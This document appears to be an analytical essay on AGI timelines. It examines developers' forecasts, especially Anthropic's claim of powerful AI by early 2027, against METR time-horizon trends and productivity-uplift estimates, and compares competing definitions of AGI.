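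Rose found that companies going public publish almost no projections, because they think the legal risk is too great. Even an honest company has reason to worry, since a court that knows the outcome may conclude that the company should have foreseen it. A developer that was privately confident of AGI by 2028 might therefore leave the date out of its prospectus on its lawyers' advice, so outsiders can infer very little from a missing date.

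American courts have a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", which lets a company defend a forecast by showing that it came with enough cautionary language and that the company didn't intend to deceive. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that private companies can use this defense as well as public ones. Companies therefore have good reason to list whatever might go wrong. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of risk factors, according to Mills, and the presence of a warning among them is not evidence that the company thinks the danger is likely or close.

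The law also limits what companies may say outside the prospectus while they are going public. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of these "gun-jumping" rules, which the agency had not updated in more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). If a developer's executives stop talking about AGI dates in the months around a share sale, they may only be following legal advice.

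### Warnings of danger

Developers who predict AGI soon often also say it could be dangerous, and some have called for the industry to slow down. People who trust these developers argue that a company interested only in sales would not say such things. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

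In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in the filing that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up business for a principle. But the principle concerned how the government could use AI, so the dispute is little help in judging whether Anthropic's predicted dates for AGI are right.

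Skeptics reply that warnings can advertise the product. A company that says its technology might threaten humanity is also saying that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to customers, recruits and investors. A company also gives up less by calling for the whole industry to slow down than by slowing down alone, because an industry-wide slowdown would hold back its competitors too. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but wouldn't otherwise slow down unless the rest of the industry did. But the company's pretraining delay a month later was a real, if modest, sacrifice, which counts against the idea that the talk of slowing down is only marketing.

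The filing fits poorly with the advertising theory. If warnings of catastrophe attracted investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to feature them in its prospectus. Yet Mowshowitz thought the company had played the danger down "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly, in an effort to sound normal. Mills called the same document an "unusually candid warning". Mills may be comparing it with other companies' prospectuses, and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. The theory could still hold for customers and recruits, who may respond to warnings differently from investors.

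Even a sincere warning about AI is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, a figure that could be the same whether AGI was two years away or twenty. Someone who fears AGI may also lean toward early dates, because preparing ten years too soon seems a much smaller mistake than preparing one year too late.

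## The case for testing developers' forecasts against measured trends

Some forecasters test a developer's forecast directly, rather than trusting or discounting it because of who made it. They work out what would have to happen on the way to the predicted date, compare that with what measured trends lead them to expect, and see which is closer to what actually happens. The most thorough example is Ryan Greenblatt's November 2025 analysis for Redwood Research of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

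### What Anthropic forecast

Anthropic said on its website in March 2025 that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Amodei. Greenblatt pointed out that the essay makes a much weaker claim. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. The wording in Anthropic's submission to the White House, "could emerge as soon as", is closer to the essay's than to the website's.

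Greenblatt read "we expect" as a chance of more than 50% and "could" as perhaps 25% or more. He took the statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" to mean perhaps an 80% chance by January 2029. That figure suggests a fairly high chance by the middle of 2027, but it also fits a chance of only 25% by then, if Anthropic thought most of the probability lay in the following year and a half.

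From his working assumption of 50% by early 2027, Greenblatt reasoned that Anthropic must have seen more than a 25% chance of powerful AI before October 2026, because a forecaster can't put all of the 50% on a few months around New Year. No developer had announced such a system by October. Someone who started with 25% before October, 25% between October and the deadline, and 50% later or never should therefore have lowered their early 2027 forecast from 50% to about 33% (25 ÷ 75) because of the passage of time alone. Other evidence from 2026 could raise or lower that figure.

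Greenblatt quoted four of the properties that Amodei's essay gives powerful AI. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing. It can use all the tools a remote worker has, such as video, a keyboard and the internet, more skillfully than the most capable people. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

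That description is vivid but a poor test. One of Amodei's examples is proving unsolved mathematical theorems. OpenAI's model did something similar in May 2026 when it disproved the unit distance conjecture, but that doesn't make it powerful AI. Greenblatt also couldn't tell whether "weeks" meant tasks that would take a person weeks or an AI that keeps running for weeks.

So he wrote a version that people could check. Powerful AI, on his reading, could do three things:

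- carry out all or nearly all AI research and development without human help, at least about as fast as people would have done it;
- do the same for the remote part of scientific research at almost any single company or laboratory, in most relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing capacity to do all of them at once.

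Greenblatt would count the forecast as clearly wrong if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He thought "early 2027" most naturally meant the first four months of the year and allowed two more to be charitable. The first test is the easiest to settle, at least for people inside the companies. Anthropic never said it would release such a system, so one could exist in secret for a while, but Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to follow soon.

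### Milestones on the way to March 2027

Waiting until July 2027 to check the forecast would leave little time to act if it turned out to be right. Greenblatt wanted earlier signs, but he knew of no milestones that Anthropic had published for the start of 2026, apart from a prediction by Amodei about how much code AI would write, so he had to construct his own.

He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI roughly reaches the level of powerful AI in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real progress was about four months behind the scenario, at the point it had reached in June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast, which he took to mean March 2027, allowed only 17 months. To meet it, progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as in a scenario that many readers already found extreme.

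Compressing the story this way gave him the following path. The speed-ups are for research engineers, who write and run the code for experiments and training. A speed-up of 3 means that AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers did all their work, including meetings and design, three times as fast.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do at the company |
|---|---|---|
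| October 2025 | 1.3 | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Most tasks that take many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
| December 2026 | – | All or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | All or nearly all AI research and development |
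| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt himself forecast much slower progress. He expected AI to reach the table's March 2026 level in December 2026, with research engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI typically completing tasks that take a person nearly a day.

He reached this forecast mainly by extrapolating METR's time horizons. If the trend continued, by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks from METR's collection about half the time, and three-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Engineering work inside an AI company is messier than METR's tasks, so he halved the 16 hours to eight, or one working day. He put the equivalent figure for October 2025 at 1.5 hours. An increase from 1.5 hours to eight in 14 months means doubling about every six months.

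On the path to powerful AI, the length of task that AI could usually complete would have to grow from one working day to ten between March and June 2026. That means doubling more than three times, in less than a month each time. METR's data showed no growth that fast. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* gave the doubling time as 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025.

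Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, compared with the 50% he attributed to Anthropic. His estimate was that high partly out of deference to Amodei and others who expected it that soon. He thought reaching it by then would probably take a breakthrough in algorithms. He did not treat the trend as certain to continue, since he also gave a 15% chance that engineers at AI companies would be working more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

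Unlike most forecasters, he also wrote down in advance how he would change his mind. If by June 2026 research engineers were working three times as fast and AI was usually completing several-week tasks, he would raise the 6% to about 15% and put his median for powerful AI at the start of 2031. The increase is modest because he expected several more obstacles between fast engineering and powerful AI. If the year went as he expected, he would move his timeline slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit that its view had failed.

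### Time horizons in 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best AI models would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and that she rounded up in case progress had accelerated. The best model METR had measured when she made the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra's forecast seemed too low.

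The estimate was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would put Opus 4.6 roughly on the trend Greenblatt used, and the high end nearly two years ahead of it. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed how much time a person would need.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, reports that METR tested Claude Mythos Preview and found a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the most METR could measure without new tasks. Greenblatt had expected 16 hours in December. Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months, down from seven. It described the measure as the length of tasks that models can "reliably complete", which is too generous. Opus 4.6, for which it quotes 12 hours, succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length.

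METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the main finding in their title, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

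That split had already appeared in the spring, when Redwood Research published Greenblatt's revised forecast. He had found that AI could do months of useful work on large software projects if it could check the results easily. The AI writes tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. In 2025 he had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By April 2026 he thought they were about twenty times as long, and that well over a hundred times as long was plausible. He said this was a key thing he had got wrong.

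He now put the probability of full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit less than 30%, up from about 15% five months earlier. That was a large revision toward Anthropic's view. But his median was still early 2031 for a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

### Engineering speed, labor uplift and overall progress

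Greenblatt's milestones also included speed-ups, which are harder to check because people use the same words for different quantities. A speed-up in research engineering covers only part of what a developer's staff do, while labor uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, can cover all technical staff, including those who choose experiments and interpret results. Overall progress also depends on computing capacity, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. A company could therefore truthfully report large engineering gains while its models improved only slightly faster than before.

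In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. It also reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

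In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April, Greenblatt doubts that the poll measured labor uplift at all. Someone who would need four times as long to do last week's work without AI isn't necessarily four times as productive, since they may have taken on that work only because AI made it easy. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that labor uplift was about 1.55 overall and about 1.75 for research engineering alone.

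The second number is the speed-up he had forecast for December 2026, reached by April. It also almost matches the 1.8 that his reconstruction of Anthropic's forecast required in March. If his guess was right, engineering at Anthropic was close to the faster path that spring, even though he was disputing a much larger claim.

He also gave a formula for getting from labor uplift to overall progress. If *L* is the labor uplift and *C* is the factor by which the computing capacity for experiments has grown, then

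speed of algorithmic research = *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵

He attributed about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, so

overall speed = ⅔ × speed of algorithmic research + ⅓

If experiments get no extra computing capacity, *C* is 1, and the formula gives these results:

| Labor uplift | Speed of algorithmic research | Overall speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
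| 1.55 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 5.3 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 2.70 |

Greenblatt's guess for April implied that AI was speeding up progress by about 18%, while a true labor uplift of 4 would have implied a speedup of about 76%. He wrote that if he came to believe the larger figure, he would move his median forecast for the Automated Coder from about four years away to 1.3 years away.

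The exponents are guesses, and he thought 0.7 and 0.3, in either order, were also somewhat plausible. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 if labor has the larger exponent, and about 21 if experiments do. Anthropic had put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40.

By November forecasters had to use this kind of formula in reverse, inferring how much AI was speeding up researchers from how fast a company was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used that estimate to calculate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's staff. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast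 to double the overall pace. If labor and experiments matter equally, AI has to multiply the staff's labor by the square of that, or between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. Cotra found the agreement surprisingly good, but stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Both numbers are far above the 1.75 Greenblatt had expected for engineers by the end of the year, and above the 5 his faster path required in September. They also make Anthropic's estimate of 40 look too high.

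Some caution is warranted because people can answer questions about their own productivity loosely, as the earlier poll shows, and because Cotra's figure depends on the assumption that AI caused the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that more compute for experiments was probably a cause too. In Greenblatt's formula, 50% more experiment compute than usual would reduce the labor uplift from 5.3 to 3.8 for a doubling.

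Randomized experiments can avoid the weaknesses of self-reports, but few exist. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold speed-up is relative to the older model, on a single task that AI can easily check. It is not comparable to the 1.8 in Greenblatt's table, which is relative to working without AI.

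### How the objections held up

Greenblatt had answered several objections to his trend-based forecast, and 2026 treated them unequally.

He was most sympathetic to the complaint that the trend was too short to trust. AI had been doing useful software engineering on its own for only about 18 months, and METR's data went back further only by including models that could barely do it. He agreed that this should make him less certain, but he kept the trend as his main guide. The objection was right, because his forecast depended on which part of a short record he extended. At the rate he used, the time horizon for AI companies' internal tasks would reach eight hours by December 2026. It would have reached about 13 hours at the 135-day doubling time he had measured in 2025, and 24 hours at the 3.5-month doubling time he later settled on for that year. Todd, who had also published figures for the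 end of 2026 by continuing trends, found them too slow as well.

Others had argued that the trend would steepen, because an AI that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. Greenblatt replied that this would have to happen within the next two doublings to make Anthropic's date likely, which seemed too soon. By April he thought the trend had already steepened for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, somewhat earlier than he had expected. He did not see the same change in work that depends on judgment, where he thought AI was improving much more slowly.

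The objection about acceleration was that AI would speed up its own development long before it could replace engineers. Greenblatt answered that even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and that such large speed-ups were further off. His estimate of the effect still looks reasonable, since Cotra also needed an enormous labor uplift to explain a doubling, but Greenblatt seems to have been wrong about how soon such speed-ups would come.

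In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this a less than 4% chance. They calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. By then, the world would have had to be nearly four months ahead of that scenario to be on Greenblatt's path to powerful AI in March 2027.

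By this one measure, events had caught up with the path he thought so unlikely. But the measure tracks the speed of progress and is little guide to what AI can do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the abilities and other quantities that *AI 2027* predicted for 2025 were progressing at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. Anthropic's date had required about 160% of the story's pace from October 2025 onward.

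Greenblatt's warning that benchmark tasks are easier than real work has held up best, and it supports later dates. In April he still thought that time horizons for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's collection, close to the factor of two he had assumed. In November the research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees. Anthropic acknowledged in mid-2026 that its models were still far behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. On Greenblatt's path, AI should be doing all or nearly all of a company's research engineering by December 2026. AI may be writing most of the code, but these results make it hard to believe that it is doing nearly all of the engineering.

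The last part of his case remains untested. Greenblatt thought that one to four years might pass between the automation of engineering and powerful AI, which must match the best people in biology and office work as well as AI research. Tadepalli similarly argues that the November evidence concerns AI research at one company and that, without data from other fields, people who expect slow progress there have no reason to change their minds. Lifland and colleagues, however, expect a quick transition. They think AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028, a period that ends six months after Greenblatt's July deadline.

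## What different people mean by AGI

Greenblatt had to write his own version of "powerful AI" before he could test Anthropic's forecast of it. Forecasts of "AGI", a more widely used term, also can't be tested until someone specifies what it means. After OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). It was Huang's second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare that anyone had achieved AGI, Constantin reported.

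AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on a test, though they have proposed dozens. In one of them, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

The choice of definition matters partly because AI is far better at some things than at others, so it could meet one definition years before another. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains that if AI had progressed from the level of a preschooler to that of a high schooler and then a PhD graduate, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. She notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away.

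### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

The best-known definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition covers work that people are paid for, and "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to approve every step. The charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers to jobs, tasks or wages.

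OpenAI has also described AGI, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both autonomy and work. In 2024 the company ranked AI progress on five levels, including one for AI that does the "work of an organization". Fortune (2024) contrasted this scale with Google DeepMind's very different one. The principles Altman published in April 2026 put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on present concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

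For several years, a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", but Microsoft's commercial rights would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the arrangement through the companies' public statements. The 2019 contract, made public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, repeated the charter's definition almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

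That definition would have been very hard to apply in a dispute, and the companies reportedly added a number to it in 2023. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, AGI meant systems that outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns owed to early investors, about $100 billion. The passage Willison quotes required only "the ability to generate" those profits, so someone would have had to judge what a system could earn, perhaps years before it earned it.

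The $100 billion figure made some sense as a contract term because it was the most that the early investors were entitled to receive, so Microsoft's rights would end at about the point when OpenAI could pay those investors in full. But it is a poor measure of intelligence. Companies with equally brilliant systems might compete so hard on price that none made much profit, and by this test none would have AGI.

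In October 2025 the companies agreed on a different procedure, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology also lasted only until AGI, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would have ended then or in 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to models and products ran through 2032 either way and included models built after AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which explains why they wanted someone else to decide.

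The panel's role did not last long. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, its license became non-exclusive, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. They are probably right, since neither exclusivity nor the revenue share now depends on AGI, though the announcement doesn't address the rights to research methods.

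OpenAI had no obvious contractual gain when Brockman said "we're there" in September 2026. If OpenAI had formally declared that it had reached AGI ten months earlier, the declaration would have gone to the panel, and billions of dollars might have depended on the verdict.

### Definitions based on human mental abilities

Google DeepMind's researchers compare AI with people's abilities more than with their jobs. In 2023 Morris and colleagues published *Levels of AGI*, which separates two things that the word "AGI" runs together: how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. They set five levels of performance:

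- emerging, about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better;
- competent, at least as good as the median skilled adult;
- expert, at the 90th percentile of skilled adults;
- virtuoso, at the 99th percentile;
- superhuman, better than everyone.

"Skilled" means skilled at the task in question, so a competent translation system has to match the median translator, which is harder than matching the median person because most people can't translate. Each level has a narrow and a general version. The best chess programs are superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI" and thought "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI".

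To count as general, a system has to handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person controls to an agent that works alone, because people may choose to keep a very capable system under close control. Under their definition, a system that could do the work would qualify even if nobody used it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up, adds a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI system should be able to match.

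Legg, who worked on the 2023 paper, sets a simpler threshold. In a podcast interview excerpted in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, he said that by AGI, "or sometimes I call minimal AGI", he means an artificial agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, his next level is full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies, followed by superintelligence.

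Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI. According to Kanchwala, Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis and Legg founded the same company and now direct the same institute, yet they use "AGI" without a qualifier for quite different thresholds.

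The Einstein Test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train today's models, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. Developers would also have to remove every later document that revealed the answer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn a definition into a number. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of intelligence testing. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and inferred a separate ability behind each group.

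Hendrycks and colleagues score AI on ten abilities, each worth 10 percentage points and divided into smaller parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Of the ten points for storing memories, four are for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories or events and three for exact recall. In one sample question, the AI has to recall a grocery list the user gave it earlier. Anyone can assess the tasks by hand, using the best tests available at the time. There is no fixed set of questions to run automatically.

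GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine out of ten for general knowledge, four out of ten for vision, and zero for storing long-term memories.

The total is a simple sum, so a system could reach 90% and still remember nothing from one day to the next, which would rule it out of almost any job. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean a system is 57% of the way to AGI. Only 100% counts as AGI, so the definition is stricter than the running score suggests.

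The ten abilities also leave out autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of several families of AGI definitions, credits this approach with setting the range of abilities in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling only at a few that suit it. But the review criticizes the definition for leaving unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. A system might answer every question a tester asked and still do nothing useful when left alone with a vague goal.

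Metaculus needs a question that someone can eventually mark as resolved. Its main AGI question asks when a developer will have built, tested and publicly announced a single system that can:

- pass for a human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it;
- assemble a detailed 1:8-scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, when someone equips it with suitable robotic hardware;
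- answer at least 90% of questions correctly across a large collection of exam subjects, and at least 75% in every subject;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

The exam and programming conditions were demanding when Metaculus wrote the question, but they are much easier for the AI models of 2026. The conditions involving the model car and the hostile judges are now harder to meet, but neither tests whether the system can do a job.

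### How the definitions compare

The table uses DeepMind's "competent" level and the 2023 contract terms as The Information reported them. "Open" means the definition doesn't settle the matter.

| Definition | Range of tasks | Human standard | Autonomy | Learning on the job | Physical work | Cost | Use in the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | High | Only if the work needs it | Open | Open | Not required |
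| OpenAI–Microsoft terms, 2023 | Most commercially valuable work | "Humans" | Open | Only if the work needs it | Open | Affects profit | Ability to earn about $100 billion |
| DeepMind's competent AGI | Wide range of mental tasks | Median skilled adult | On a separate scale | Required | Left out | Open | Not required |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Mental tasks people typically do | Typical person | An "agent", degree open | Implied | Left out | Open | Not required |
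| Hassabis's AGI | All human mental abilities | Includes the greatest scientists | Einstein Test needs it | Implied | Open | Open | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | Well-educated adult | Not tested | Memory required | Left out | Open | Not required |
| Metaculus | Four tests | Depends on the test | Needed to build the model | Not tested | Required | Open | Not required, but needs an announcement |

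Fewer definitions in the table specify cost than any other criterion, although an employer would ask about it first. The human standards also differ more than they seem to. A "well-educated adult" has one person's education, but matching the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks means being a decent accountant, translator and programmer at once, which no human can do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the difference and describe their own standard as human-level AI rather than "economy-level AI".

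### A mathematician that can't keep an office job

The first hard case is a system that proves famous theorems but couldn't hold an ordinary office job for a month. Mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 come close to a real example. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version verified in the proof-checking language Lean. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimization.

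These results would not raise the score that Hendrycks and colleagues use. GPT-5 already got full marks for mathematics in 2025, because the test covers only roughly what a well-educated adult knows, including calculus. The results count for little under OpenAI's charter, since very few people earn a living by proving theorems. They are a narrow success on DeepMind's scale, at the virtuoso or superhuman level. They would not count at all toward Metaculus's criteria.

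AI systems with uneven abilities fit worst on Legg's scale, which puts typical mental tasks at the bottom and exceptional achievements higher up. People usually progress in that order. A system that settled the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't manage a shared calendar would have done something from the top of the scale without reaching the bottom.

The proofs count most under Hassabis's definition, but they would not pass his Einstein Test. The AI had to prove or disprove conjectures that mathematicians had already stated precisely, whereas Einstein had to find the right question and the right concepts before there was anything to prove. This difference matters, but it isn't sharp, because great proofs often need new concepts too.

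GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, according to figures that AGI Society collected. Benchmark tasks aren't a random sample of office work, so the OSWorld score doesn't mean it would fail at a quarter of a normal job. But when Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's tasks in November, none met its standard for employees. A month of office work requires remembering what a colleague said three weeks ago and noticing when priorities change.

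Some of that shortfall may come from the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software. The same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone applying a definition of AGI therefore has to decide whether "the system" means the model alone or the model with its supporting software. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

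A company's achievements may also come from several systems. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it. AGI Society cautioned that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them. Huang's claim was about what had arrived with Astra, so the proof supports it only weakly. This objection would be much weaker if a developer joined its models so smoothly that users noticed only one assistant.

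### All remote work, but no manual work

A system that can do every job people do through a computer but can't lift a box is competent AGI on DeepMind's scale, and presumably minimal AGI too. It ought to meet Hassabis's definition as well, since a theoretical physicist can work remotely. It doesn't meet Metaculus's criteria unless it can also control robotic hands well enough to build the car.

The charter gives no clear answer. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimates that 37% of US jobs can be done entirely from home, and that those jobs account for 46% of wages. By either measure the system falls short of "most economically valuable work", though only narrowly by wages. But many other jobs include work that a computer could do, such as a builder's estimates or a nurse's records, and counting tasks instead of whole jobs might take the total past half. OpenAI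 would have to say what it meant by "most" to settle this, because studying the system more closely would not.

### Able to do the work, but too expensive

In the last case, the system can do the work of a good accountant but costs $600 for work a person does for $60. Definitions based on ability count it as AGI, and Morris and colleagues deliberately wrote theirs so that a system can qualify without being deployed. The system would probably have failed the profit test in the 2023 contract, because few customers would pay that price. Under the charter, whether it counts as AGI depends on whether "outperform" includes price, as employers would say it does.

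What AI can do often depends on how much someone is willing to spend, so the question of cost often can't be left until after engineers know what AI can do. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a certain proof on each independent attempt, and each attempt costs $100. Someone with $100 probably won't get a proof, but someone with $6,000 can pay for 60 attempts, which gives a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of at least one success.

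This works for mathematics because Lean can pick out the one correct proof among 60, whereas an office worker who writes 60 replies to an angry client still has to know which one to send. Extra spending therefore raises measured ability most where computers can check the answers. A definition with no limit on cost makes AI look better at mathematics than at office work, even if its underlying ability is the same in both.

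### Disagreements about words and about intelligence

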